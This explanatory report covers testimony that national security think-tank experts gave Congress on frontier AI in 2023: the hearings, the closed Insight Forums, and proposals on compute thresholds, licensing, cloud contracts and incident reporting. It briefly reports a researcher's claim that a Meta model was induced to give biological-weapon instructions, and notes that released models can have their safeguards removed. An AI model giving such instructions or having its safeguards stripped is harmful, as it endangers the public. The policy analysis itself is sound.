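# Think-tank national security experts' testimony to Congress on frontier AI in 2023

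## How Congress took evidence on AI in 2023, and who the think-tank witnesses were

In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, committees in both chambers of the US Congress called witnesses to explain what the new AI systems could do and what the government should do about them. The witnesses included company executives, AI ethics researchers and civil liberties advocates. Others came from think tanks that work on national security: the RAND Corporation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Much of their advice concerned frontier models, which are AI models at or beyond the most capable level of their time, usually general in purpose and very costly to train.

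Congress had little AI law to build on. Its main AI statute was the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which members discussed at a June 2023 hearing (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The act supported research, workforce training and technical standards, but put no duties on the companies that build large models. In September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney of Utah told three of the think-tank experts that the country was starting from "no safeguards at all" and asked them how to get to the safeguards they wanted.

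### Committee hearings

Work on a hearing starts weeks ahead, with the choice of witnesses. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, described his practice in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the committee's printed record of a March 8 hearing. Preparation for that hearing had taken about a month. The Republican minority could name a witness, and staff from both parties interviewed everyone who was to appear.

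Peters was explaining this because the arrangement had just broken down. On the Friday evening before the Wednesday hearing, Republicans had proposed that the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video. Peters insisted that Peterson appear in person and do the usual interview. Senator Ron Johnson called that a veto over the minority's choice of witness, read parts of Peterson's statement aloud and announced that no Republicans would attend. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, testified that morning mostly to the committee's Democrats.

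Witnesses submit a written statement before the hearing and then speak, usually for five minutes. The spoken statement is typically a shortened version of the written one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Both versions matter to anyone tracing a proposal into law, because the spoken one can leave out a qualification in the written text. Some committees, including Peters's, also put witnesses under oath.

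Members' questions follow the testimony, and committee staff often draft them. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing on September 19, 2023, published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the chairman set five-minute rounds in order of seniority. Five minutes is short for a technical subject, and the exchanges tend to show what a member has not understood as much as what the witness knows. Senator Romney told the three experts that he understood "about half" of their recommendations and that even this might be an overstatement. He doubted that senators could draft a bill on the matter themselves and wanted to know whom to put in charge.

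Members may also send written questions after a hearing, and the answers go into the printed record, sometimes months later. Four of the five witnesses at the June hearing, including Matheny, answered such questions. Meta replied in January 2024 to questions from the September intelligence hearing. The House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), which covers a July hearing on AI in warfare, contains no post-hearing questions.

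### The closed AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought hearings were too slow for AI. In June 2023 he promised a series of "Insight Forums" instead, and he hosted nine of them between September 13 and December 6 with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Miller (2023) followed the series for the website Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, compiling attendance lists and interviewing attendees.

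The forums were private and had many more participants than a hearing, where a committee might hear three to five witnesses. The eighth forum, on long-term risks, had 17 participants, who spent an hour on risks and another on remedies. Schumer opened it by asking each of them to state, in 30 seconds or less, the probability that highly general AI would end in catastrophe. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 participants, including four from CSIS, CSET and CNAS and none from RAND.

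Miller thought the ninth forum was perhaps the least balanced of the series, with two civil liberties groups and one labor union among executives and advisers mostly from technology and defense companies. Schumer's first questions were to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about the military advantage AI could bring. The discussion leaned toward competition with China, procurement, and recruiting technical staff.

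The Senate published no transcript. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists prepared statements from all 21 participants, and the only other record is what participants chose to tell reporters. Readers can check how a witness at a hearing answered when a senator pushed back, but they mostly can't do this for the forums, so there is less evidence of what Michèle Flournoy or Jack Shanahan of CNAS advised there than of what Matheny advised.

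A little of what senators heard in private came out in public hearings. Less than a week after the first forum, Senator Maggie Hassan opened her questions at a public hearing by repeating a researcher's closed-door claim that his team had got a Meta model to give instructions for a biological weapon for $800 and a few hours' work. She was questioning RAND's Jeff Alstott, and the claim entered the printed record.

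### The institutions and their witnesses

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that has worked on US national security since the 1940s. In 2023 it ran four federally funded research and development centers, standing research units sponsored by government departments. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny named the sponsors as the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Air Force and Homeland Security. Federal agencies supply most of RAND's income, but philanthropic money paid for some of its AI work, and that funding later became a point of dispute.

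CSET is a research center at Georgetown University that studies the security effects of new technology. Matheny became its founding director in 2019. Most of its funding has come from philanthropic grants. The largest were from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

CSIS, founded in 1962, is a large Washington institute for foreign and defense policy. Companies, foundations, individuals and governments, including foreign ones, contribute to its budget.

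CNAS, which Flournoy co-founded in 2007, is a smaller Washington institute that focuses more narrowly on defense and security. Its money comes from foundations, governments and companies, including defense contractors.

Nearly all the principal witnesses had previously held government posts, and several had worked in the same few offices. One was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. Matheny (2023), in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, listed his service as its director, on the White House National Security Council, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. The chairman at the June hearing introduced him as a veteran of the National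 Security Agency, which is not on that list. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, had co-founded an IARPA office for anticipating technological developments and had been chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security.

Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked in the same two White House offices as Matheny. He had been director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and assistant director for technology competition and risks at the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

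Gregory Allen of CSIS and Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had both served at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. Shanahan was its first director, and Allen was its director of strategy and policy. When Romney asked who in government could handle the problem, Allen said that the center had authority for 100 staff but that the military personnel it received did not necessarily know anything about AI.

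Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012. When she came to the forum, she chaired CNAS and was managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm. Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow at CSET, had been the National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia. In that post, according to CSET's *Anna Puglisi*, she advised senior officials, universities and companies on protecting technology.

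These overlapping careers affect how much weight to give the witnesses' agreement. Matheny had run the institute that Murdick later led, so similar recommendations from the two are not fully independent. But the witnesses did not always agree. On September 19, Murdick spoke directly after Alstott, who had warned that AI was lowering the barriers to biological attack. Murdick told the senators that the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures probably deserved higher priority.

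The witnesses spoke for themselves and not for their institutions. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Allen said that CSIS takes no policy positions and that his views were not those of the center or the Defense Department. Jensen (2023), in *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, made the same disclaimer for CSIS and for Marine Corps University, where he taught. Kitchen (2023), in *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, made it for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024), testimony given the following January in a "personal capacity", has a similar disclaimer. It is therefore safer to attribute recommendations to Allen or Alstott than to CSIS or RAND, although the line is harder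 to draw for Matheny, who was RAND's chief executive.

The distinction also affects what the public learns about witnesses' funding. House witnesses mark on a disclosure form whether they represent "self" or an organization. House rules call for them to disclose relevant federal grants and contracts, and foreign government payments, that they or an entity they represent received. Read literally, the rules let a scholar who marks "self" leave out the employer's funding. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight examined how think tanks comply, and its *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* concludes that the rules do not require disclosure of every potential foreign conflict of interest.

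RAND describes the first of the main appearances in 2023 as an "open panel meeting" with the heads of other research organizations, not a formal hearing. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the official notice for Puglisi's September appearance.

| Date (2023) | Body | Witness | Institution | Subject |
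|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (open panel meeting) | Matheny | RAND | Synthetic biology and AI as security threats |
| March 8 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Jason Matheny | RAND | Risks and opportunities of AI |
| April 19 | Senate Armed Services Committee, cybersecurity subcommittee | Jason Matheny | RAND | AI in Defense Department operations |
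| June 22 | House Science, Space, and Technology Committee | Jason Matheny; Dewey Murdick | RAND; CSET | AI innovation in the national interest |
| July 18 | House Armed Services Committee, cyber and innovation subcommittee | Klon Kitchen | AEI | AI on the battlefield |
| September 7 | Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee | Anna Puglisi | CSET | AI and the Department of Energy |
| September 19 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, emerging threats subcommittee | Gregory Allen; Jeff Alstott; Dewey Murdick | CSIS; RAND; CSET | Security threats from advanced technology |
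| September 19 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Benjamin Jensen | CSIS | AI, intelligence and national security |
| December 6 | Eighth AI Insight Forum (closed) | Huey-Meei Chang | CSET | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" |
| December 6 | Ninth AI Insight Forum (closed) | Gregory Allen; Michèle Flournoy; Anna Puglisi; Jack Shanahan | CSIS; CNAS; CSET; CNAS | National security |

The two hearings on September 19 began within a minute of each other. Fourteen senators attended the hearing where Jensen appeared with Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Five attended the hearing with Allen, Alstott and Murdick, where the witnesses made some of the year's most specific proposals for frontier models.

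### Terms the witnesses used

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In June, Matheny proposed that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Alstott suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips for a computing cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that can work together on one training run. Officials can count chips before any training starts. If each chip completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for the best chips of 2023, a cluster that size would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. A company could therefore own a reportable cluster and never carry out a reportable training run.

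A fixed numerical threshold also becomes outdated, since a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Alstott allowed for this by suggesting that security duties apply to models several times larger than any that existed when he spoke.

Red teaming means testing a system by having people try to make it fail or cause harm. The practice is older than modern AI, and Matheny used the term in March for exercises that probe cyber defenses. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher at Harvard, defined it more narrowly for the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, as AI companies giving invited outside experts special access to find flaws in their models. She said this had traditionally happened in private, with the company deciding what the public would learn.

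The remaining terms describe how much power the government would have over a developer. A reporting requirement is a duty to tell the government about a model, training run or cluster. Once the company has filed, it can carry on without permission. Registration places the company or model on a government list so that officials know whom to oversee, and it also requires no approval. Licensing requires the government's approval before the activity can go ahead, so a backlog at the agency delays the developer's work, whereas a backlog of reports only leaves them unread.

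Some witnesses used the word "license" in other senses. In April, Matheny spoke of licensing harmless uses of advanced chips as part of export controls, the government's limits on selling certain technology to certain countries or buyers. In September, Murdick compared AI to driving and imagined a license for users of a certain kind of model, who would first have to learn when to trust its output. Alstott did not use the word in his opening statement that day, but he in effect proposed licensing developers, with independent assessments before, during and after training and the possibility of holding back a model that failed.

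## RAND's case for overseeing hardware, training and release

RAND's witnesses appeared before Congress five times in 2023. In February Matheny asked for better intelligence on AI. By September Alstott was proposing to let the government stop a company from releasing an unsafe model. Alstott wrote that his testimony built on Matheny's, and both men described the problem in the same way.

### Why AI is hard for the government to watch

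At the February panel, Matheny paired AI with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, and gave four reasons why both pose problems for intelligence agencies. Much of the work happens in private companies, which the agencies often don't prioritize for intelligence collection. The technologies advance faster than the government can change its policies or organization. Most of the people who can assess them work in the private sector, and few have worked on national security. The technologies also lack "conventional intelligence signatures," the outward signs that let an analyst tell a harmful program from a harmless one. A uranium enrichment plant needs distinctive equipment, but a data center looks the same from outside whether its owner is training a model to repair software or to break into it.

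Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, repeated the list to senators in March and added that investigators might not be able to identify an attacker with certainty.

None of this leads directly to rules for developers. Matheny's six recommendations in February all concerned the intelligence agencies. He wanted them to collect more intelligence on foreign AI and biology programs, give security clearances to hundreds of leading private-sector scientists and engineers, and share classified findings with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. The speed of AI progress is even a reason to be cautious about regulation, since a rule that suits this year's models may suit next year's badly. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California said in June that she feared Congress or the agencies would make mistakes for this reason if they set up a licensing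 system.

The argument for regulation also depends on the claim that nobody can recall a model after publication. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone with a copy can duplicate it, run it on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards. In a Washington Post article that August, Matheny gave the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with researchers. He wrote that at least two of them released it online and that Meta could not get it off the internet. He thought LLaMA was relatively harmless, though it could help someone write fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. He worried that a more capable model could be stolen or leaked.

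### Three places to intervene

If officials can't undo a release, they have to act before it. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) divided a model's life into three stages and asked for oversight of each. The first is hardware, thousands of advanced chips in one place. The second is training on those chips, which costs millions of dollars and which Alstott expected to cost billions soon. The third is release. The company can keep the model file and let the public use the model through an internet interface, so that it can still block a user or correct a fault. Or it can publish the whole file, after which, he wrote, proliferation "essentially cannot be stopped."

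Officials would learn different things at each stage. Large clusters are physical and expensive, so a record of them would show who could train a frontier model, though not what the model could do. That would partly make up for the missing intelligence signatures. Tests during and after training might reveal the model's abilities, but a thief could copy the model before the company decided whether to release it. Alstott therefore wanted security duties to start with training and cover the people who run the hardware as well as those who write the code.

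Theft was also a central concern for Matheny. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's April hearing, he said that he lay awake over AI-designed cyber and biological weapons, and that these were most likely to come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He called poor security at American AI companies the strongest argument for a pause in development, but he did not ask for one because he thought a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible."

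Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, objected at the same hearing that guarding models only delays the spread of knowledge, because researchers publish papers and doctoral theses about the methods. He thought the United States would do better to rely on its military data, which rivals could not copy in the same way. Matheny could accept much of this, since he had described the export controls on chips as a way to "at least delay" China, and delay is useful if the government uses the time to build defenses. But Lospinoso's objection weakens the case for any measure whose benefit depends on keeping a model secret permanently.

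*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argues that the effects of regulation may also be impossible to undo. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so a government set on preventing misuse would have to deny the public direct access to the models and allow only a narrow, controlled service. The companies with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else. This is a serious objection to limits on publishing models. It has much less force against a duty to report a cluster, because Congress could repeal that duty without leaving anyone with special powers.

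At the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's June hearing, witnesses also differed on whether to regulate AI models or their uses. The chairman, Frank Lucas, asked Matheny to compare broad restrictions on AI development with rules for particular uses, such as the standards the Department of Transportation can set for self-driving cars. Matheny replied that officials may not know enough in advance to specify the uses of the largest models. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, preferred rules for uses and compared AI to software, which governments regulate by use.

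The two answers suit different harms. A regulator can set standards for a bank's chatbot because it knows who operates it and for what purpose, but it has no such control over an attacker who has downloaded a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later suggested regulating the large companies that develop frontier models instead, arguing that rules for models and rules for uses may both miss the most worrying risks.

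### How the recommendations changed from March to September

Most of the eight actions that Matheny listed in March concerned the government's own work: cyber defense, technical standards, intelligence collection, temporary jobs for outside experts, and biosecurity. He wanted federal purchases of AI to include safety and security requirements. He was tentative about wider regulation, saying the government should "consider" a regulatory framework after weighing the risks and benefits of AI for security, civil liberties and competitiveness. He said it should also "consider" tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for.

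In April Matheny made a more specific proposal, a reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand certain things from companies for national defense, including information. Companies would report large clusters, training runs and trained models, and he gave example thresholds for each. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which RAND staff helped draft, later used the act to require reports. Matheny also asked for research into on-chip controls, features built into AI chips that could prevent anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

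Matheny went further in his answers to senators that day than in his written testimony. "I think we need a licensing regime," he told Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's chairman. He said the government should be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world" and that their makers must guarantee their security before deploying them. When Senator Mike Rounds compared AI to an aircraft's autopilot at the end of the hearing, Matheny called the existing systems "co-pilots in training" and said the country needed a licensing regime that would require them to earn a pilot's license.

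By June, Matheny had made the checks on models a recommendation in his prepared remarks. He asked the government to ensure that AI developers assess risks before training very large models, and carry out safety evaluations and red teaming before deploying them. As he worded it, the developers would do this themselves. He wanted more resources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards and measurement methods. He also recommended prizes for safety research, because with them the government pays only for results and small businesses can compete without writing grant applications.

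In September Alstott replaced the developers' own checks with independent assessments at each stage, the proposal that amounted to licensing. A developer might have to stop until it had fixed any serious problem. His five other proposals were:

- a requirement to report clusters and secure them, with checks on anyone who runs a very large computation on them;
- security duties for frontier developers, to prevent theft and leaks;
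- a "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies could tell each other about faults in their systems;
- identity checks on customers of companies that make DNA to order or sell the machines that do so;
- screening of any synthetic genetic material longer than about 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, for its potential to cause disease.

The two proposals on DNA address the biological threat that Alstott put at the center of his case. They would apply whether or not an attacker had used AI, and they are a second line of defense in case a dangerous model gets out.

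The table sets out the thresholds. The June entries come from Matheny's spoken statement.

| Date (2023) | Witness | Chips in a cluster | Training compute | Model size | Main request on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 8 | Matheny | No figure | No figure | No figure | "Consider" a regulatory framework and hardware tracking |
| April 19 | Matheny | More than 1,000 | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 100 billion parameters | Reporting under the Defense Production Act; customer checks and security terms in defense contracts |
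| June 22 | Matheny | No figure | More than 10^26 operations | No figure | Reporting; risk assessment before training; red teaming before deployment |
| September 19 | Alstott | More than 10,000 | More than 10^26 operations | No figure | Cluster reporting; security duties; independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models |

The April figure of 10^27 and the June figure of 10^26 use different units, so the June threshold is not necessarily stricter. Matheny gave the April figure in "bit operations", which he did not define. By one common convention, an operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, so 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. That would make the June threshold slightly more lenient. The number of chips rose tenfold between April and September, and the threshold for parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training,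 disappeared.

Over the year, the proposals came to cover fewer companies and require more of them. The June proposal gave a training run of 10^26 operations as an example of something to report. Under the September proposal, a run of that size could trigger security requirements and an outside assessment that might halt the project. Both men offered their figures as examples, and neither explained in any detail in the April or September statements how he had arrived at them.

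Some of the apparent hardening also reflects differences in audience. Matheny told the intelligence committee what intelligence agencies could do, the armed services subcommittee what the Defense Department could do, and the science committee what lay within its jurisdiction. The comparison between March and September is more reliable, because Alstott addressed a subcommittee of the same Senate committee that Matheny had addressed in March. Between those two appearances, the wording changed from "consider" to "require." But Matheny had already called for licensing aloud in April, so in September RAND's witnesses may have been putting into writing a view he had held for months.

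Alstott left open who should hold the new power. According to the record of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Romney asked him where in government to put it. Alstott said existing agencies could deal with most uses of AI, such as the Department of Transportation with self-driving cars, but no part of government had clear authority to stop somebody from deploying a system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He named four options: a new independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Whichever Congress chose would need enough technical knowledge to recognize the danger and the legal power to act on it. He suggested starting with national security and public safety, since Americans broadly agree on those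 even though they disagree about many values.

### Using federal contracts to reach private developers

Matheny also proposed using the government's own purchasing to impose safety duties. Federal agencies rent a great deal of computing from cloud companies, and under his plan they would write a know-your-customer rule into those contracts. The cloud company would have to check the identity and activities of every customer that wanted to train a large model, including private customers that did no business with the government. In June he added that the contracts could also require red teaming and other evaluation before such a customer trained or deployed its model, and a developer that refused would have to find its computing elsewhere.

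He told Lucas that this might be among "the highest leverage points of governance," and the structure of the industry supports his view. Lofgren observed at the June hearing that basically three companies had the computing capacity for large language models. Shahin Farshchi, an investor who testified beside Matheny, said AI startups depended on Google, Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers. Terms in a few contracts could therefore reach many developers. In July, CNAS (2023) recommended a similar condition for AI companies as well as cloud companies.

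Matheny cited the Common Rule, the federal ethics policy for research on human subjects, as a precedent. He told Representative Ted Lieu of California that a research organization with a federal contract must make sure the organizations it works with follow the rule, even those without a federal contract. He said the government "could require the same for safety testing for AI."

Matheny's comparison to the Common Rule is weaker than he made it sound. The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports, including the work of other institutions taking part in that research. It doesn't automatically cover a privately funded study at a university that also has federal grants, although some universities have chosen to apply it to all their studies. A startup that rents Amazon's computers to train its own model is like the privately funded study. Matheny's clause would therefore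 extend the rule's principle considerably, from partners in government-backed work to customers who share a supplier with the government.

Research institutions can also apply established procedures, such as review boards and consent forms. Matheny acknowledged that no system existed for assessing the safety and reliability of AI before wide deployment. A contract can require a company to run a test only if someone has specified it.

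Matheny described the clause's scope in two ways on the same day. He spoke to Lucas about models trained on "infrastructure that is currently federally contracted." A cloud company might avoid that version by serving the government from separate data centers. He spoke to Lieu about any computing provider with a federal contract, and that wording would bind the whole company. Neither version would cover a developer that trained on its own machines and sold nothing to the government.

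Cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest as enforcers. Farshchi said that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI startups on condition that the startups spend the money on the investor's computing, citing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. Such a cloud company would have to judge the safety of both its competitors and a business it had invested in. Matheny did not address this in his spoken testimony. A workable clause would probably need outside testers or a government audit.

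### The comparison with rocket launches

The strongest measure RAND's witnesses asked for was the power to block a model's release. Alstott defended it by comparing it to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) review of rocket launches. He explained the comparison when Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma asked the panel to define "responsible AI," a phrase Alstott called too vague to be useful. He said that physics has no concept of a responsible launch, but people don't want rockets to fall on their houses, so the government approves only launches that point away from houses. He argued that officials should likewise identify the largest threats AI poses to national security and public safety, and check each powerful model for them before it is released.

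Launch approval is a good analogy for what he wanted. It applies to a few very large projects and leaves the rest of engineering alone, just as a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most AI work. Approval comes before launch because a rocket can't be recalled. The reviewer can judge whether a mission endangers the public without deciding whether it is worthwhile.

The comparison fails because nobody could calculate the risk of an AI model in 2023 the way engineers can for a rocket launch. Engineers can calculate where a rocket will go, how often its parts fail, where debris would land and how many people live there, so FAA rules can limit each launch to 0.0001 expected casualties among the public. An official deciding whether to approve or stop an AI model would have had no comparable figure and little other evidence. Alstott acknowledged in his statement that the sciences of explaining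 AI behavior and assessing dangerous capabilities were "still in their infancy." When Senator Hassan asked him about biological weapons, he said RAND was still running an experiment to find out whether teams with AI could plan an attack faster than teams without it, and he could not discuss interim results.

A rocket also has one flight path, which its operator chooses. An assessor of a published model would have to predict what its many users, some of whom will modify it, might do with it over several years.

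These difficulties make it important to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Alstott wrote that the government could hold back models that assessors had found "insufficiently safe," but he did not say what should happen when they could not tell. His wording suggests that such models would be approved. His comparison with the FAA suggests that they would be refused, because a launch operator has to show that it meets the limit before it may fly. A new agency with immature tests would let nearly everything through if it approved uncertain cases, and could stop nearly everything if it refused them.

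RAND's witnesses asked for research that would make such a review more dependable. In June Matheny proposed ambitious federal projects on evaluating AI systems before deployment and on designing systems that would keep to a set of values in every situation. In September Alstott recommended work on interpretability, which studies a model's internal activity to learn how it represents concepts and makes decisions. He warned that such methods would fail over the long term unless they improved as fast as the models did.

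### Whether safety rules help American companies

Both men told Congress that it could have this oversight without losing ground to China. Alstott said his measures would "not come at the cost of U.S. innovation" and would strengthen American competitiveness. He wrote that early tests would also save companies money, because problems cost less to fix before a model is finished. Matheny said that in aviation and pharmaceuticals, government standards and testing made products safer, customers trusted them, and American companies came to lead the market. He thought safety could distinguish American AI in the same way, and said this was one reason many AI companies wanted government oversight.

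Rumman Chowdhury offered some support from her experience helping large companies adopt AI. She said that when they decided against it, 99 percent of the time they could not reliably trust or predict what the system would do. They also did not know whether they would be breaking the law. Clear standards would have shown them where they could safely go ahead. Her evidence is about companies that buy and use AI, so it does not show that a developer gains from having to seek approval before training a model.

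The examples of aircraft and medicines are also weak because airline passengers and patients bear the risk themselves, and so have reason to prefer the safer product. The dangers that most concerned RAND's witnesses, pandemics and cyberattacks, would mainly harm people who had never bought the model. A company that spends heavily to keep its model from helping a terrorist may gain few customers by doing so. Because the market won't reward this precaution, the government has good reason to step in, but the precaution is also likely to cost the company money.

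Matheny also argued that a major accident or misuse in the United States could destroy the country's lead, just as nuclear accidents set back public acceptance of nuclear power. One careless company could damage the whole industry, so its competitors would benefit from a rule that restrained it. But the nuclear example is awkward for advocates of licensing, because federal licensing of American reactors prevented neither the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 nor the loss of public confidence that followed.

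At the June hearing, Dewey Murdick of CSET gave an example of security rules hurting American companies. When the United States restricted satellite technology to keep it from China, he said, the American share of the market fell as Japanese and European companies developed satellites without parts covered by American arms export rules. Murdick argued that competitors adapt to whatever Congress does, so someone has to monitor the effects and adjust the policy. He was not arguing against regulation. The satellite rules limited who could buy a product and did not test whether it was safe, so his example counts mainly against the parts of RAND's program that would restrict the sale of chips or the sharing of models.

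Delangue objected to those restrictions. He said that secrecy had slowed the United States more than China in recent years, and that American leadership in AI had come from openly published research and software. His company's business depends on open models, and he gave the committee no measurements to support these claims. Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, asked how the United States could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue replied that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for "transformer," a design that its inventors had published for anyone to use.

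## CSET, CSIS and CNAS: staged regulation, stronger agencies and military adoption

Dewey Murdick of CSET shared a panel with a RAND witness twice in 2023. The RAND witnesses, Matheny and Alstott, wanted someone to examine the largest models before the public could use them. Murdick thought the government did not yet know enough about how AI systems fail, and both times he wanted it to start by learning more. Gregory Allen of CSIS agreed with RAND about licensing the most advanced models, but said so only in writing. Most of the other experts from CSET, CSIS and CNAS talked about how fast the armed forces and intelligence agencies could adopt AI, and about competition with China.

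### Murdick: collect evidence first

In June Murdick asked for incident reporting, in which people notify the government or another body when an AI system fails or hurts someone, and in September he said that some of it should be mandatory. According to the record of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he told Senator Romney that officials learn from reports what is breaking, and that evidence of harm helps get a slow government to act. Romney had also asked how much time the country had. Murdick thought it had no time to wait before collecting this information, since each day of delay left more harms unrecorded. He said "I think we got some time there" about anything like Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films.

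Murdick also wanted investment in auditors to check what companies say about their systems, whether the auditors worked for private firms, civil society groups or the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. He told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee that overseers would have to learn how to request a company's model and training data, and admitted, "We don't know how to do that." In September he added that nobody knew which questions would reveal the level of threat, or how officials could work closely with the industry without being captured by it. RAND's independent assessors would have faced the same problems, and companies would have had to wait for their answer before launching a product.

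His plan for the agencies was just as gradual. Many already have legal powers that reach AI, and he named the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Aviation Administration. He wanted the government to catalog those powers, decide whether they were adequate and make small adjustments where they weren't. A new body could then check how existing agencies were overseeing AI, send people with a problem to the right office, and deal with whatever no agency covered. In June, Murdick called the licensing of AI software "a common proposal we hear." He said it would probably require updated powers for existing agencies and perhaps a new agency, but in his spoken testimony he did not say whether he favored it.

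Drawing on his years at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, he warned Romney that new organizations make mistakes when they get a lot of money at once, and that giving them a little and then forgetting them does not work either. He wanted Congress to release money in stages, each tied to a clear milestone, and told the senators at the end of the hearing that "only in Greek mythology do complex systems spring into existence." He said, though, that staged funding was not his expertise and that he did not know how to arrange it.

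Murdick wanted Congress to treat its own laws in the same way, the lesson he had drawn from the satellite export rules. He compared the United States and China to wrestlers who keep responding to each other's grip. He also wanted early warning of dangers that had not yet arrived. When Senator Hassan asked about quantum sensors, he suggested paying analysts to break down the research and write down which advances would make which capabilities possible, so that the government would know what to watch for. He wanted similar monitoring for superintelligent AI, which he said did not exist and nobody really knew how to build.

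Most of these steps are inexpensive and easy to reverse, and they would leave Congress better informed whatever it decided next. But incident reports describe harms that have already happened. They work well for frequent failures, such as a chatbot giving patients bad advice, because many small cases reveal a pattern. They work badly for the events RAND's witnesses feared most, where the first report might come from a hospital in the middle of a pandemic. Murdick's monitoring of research might give some warning, but he did not say what officials should be able to do with it, whereas Alstott wanted them to be able to stop the model.

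Murdick was also more doubtful than Matheny about hardware controls. Senator Hassan hoped that AI would one day run only on chips with built-in protections, and Matheny had asked for research on such controls. Murdick told Hassan that he knew of "no clear direction of how that could even be implemented," though he thought it might be possible after some fairly fundamental research. His answer was compatible with Matheny's request, but it made the kind of legal requirement Hassan described look distant.

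### Training and licensing the users

Murdick expected the next decade of AI to depend on what he called human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work together on a task. He told the House committee that he lay awake worrying about people who trust a machine when they shouldn't, distrust it when they should rely on it, or let it manipulate them. He had seen military units train together until each member knew what the others would do, and he thought doctors should train with their AI tools in a similar way.

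The license he suggested in September, similar to a driver's license, would certify that someone had done this training for a certain type of model. He thought the government could introduce it without any new science, since it already licenses people for many things. The license would mainly prevent accidents by well-meaning users. It would do little to stop someone who stole or downloaded a model to misuse it, and unlike Alstott's proposal, it would put no duty on the company that built the model.

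For everyone else, Murdick wanted AI literacy taught in schools and through professional certificates and community colleges. One of the first uses of language models he came across was by the owner of a landscaping business, who had trouble writing and used a model to draft proposals for customers. More broadly, Murdick thought citizens could not debate AI sensibly without understanding it. He also wanted the United States to keep more of its foreign students. Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina cited a CSET finding that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs came from abroad, and Murdick pointed to Canada, where an approved immigrant's whole family could start work on the same day.

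In his closing remarks in September he raised software liability, the law on who pays when software causes harm. He argued that Congress can't respond to each new technique, but that settling this question would lead many other people to change their behavior without further instruction. He did not say how to settle it. A law that made developers pay for any misuse of their models would discourage them from publishing the models at all. Limiting liability to carelessness would first require a standard of care, which hardly existed in 2023. Liability also works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough about causing one.

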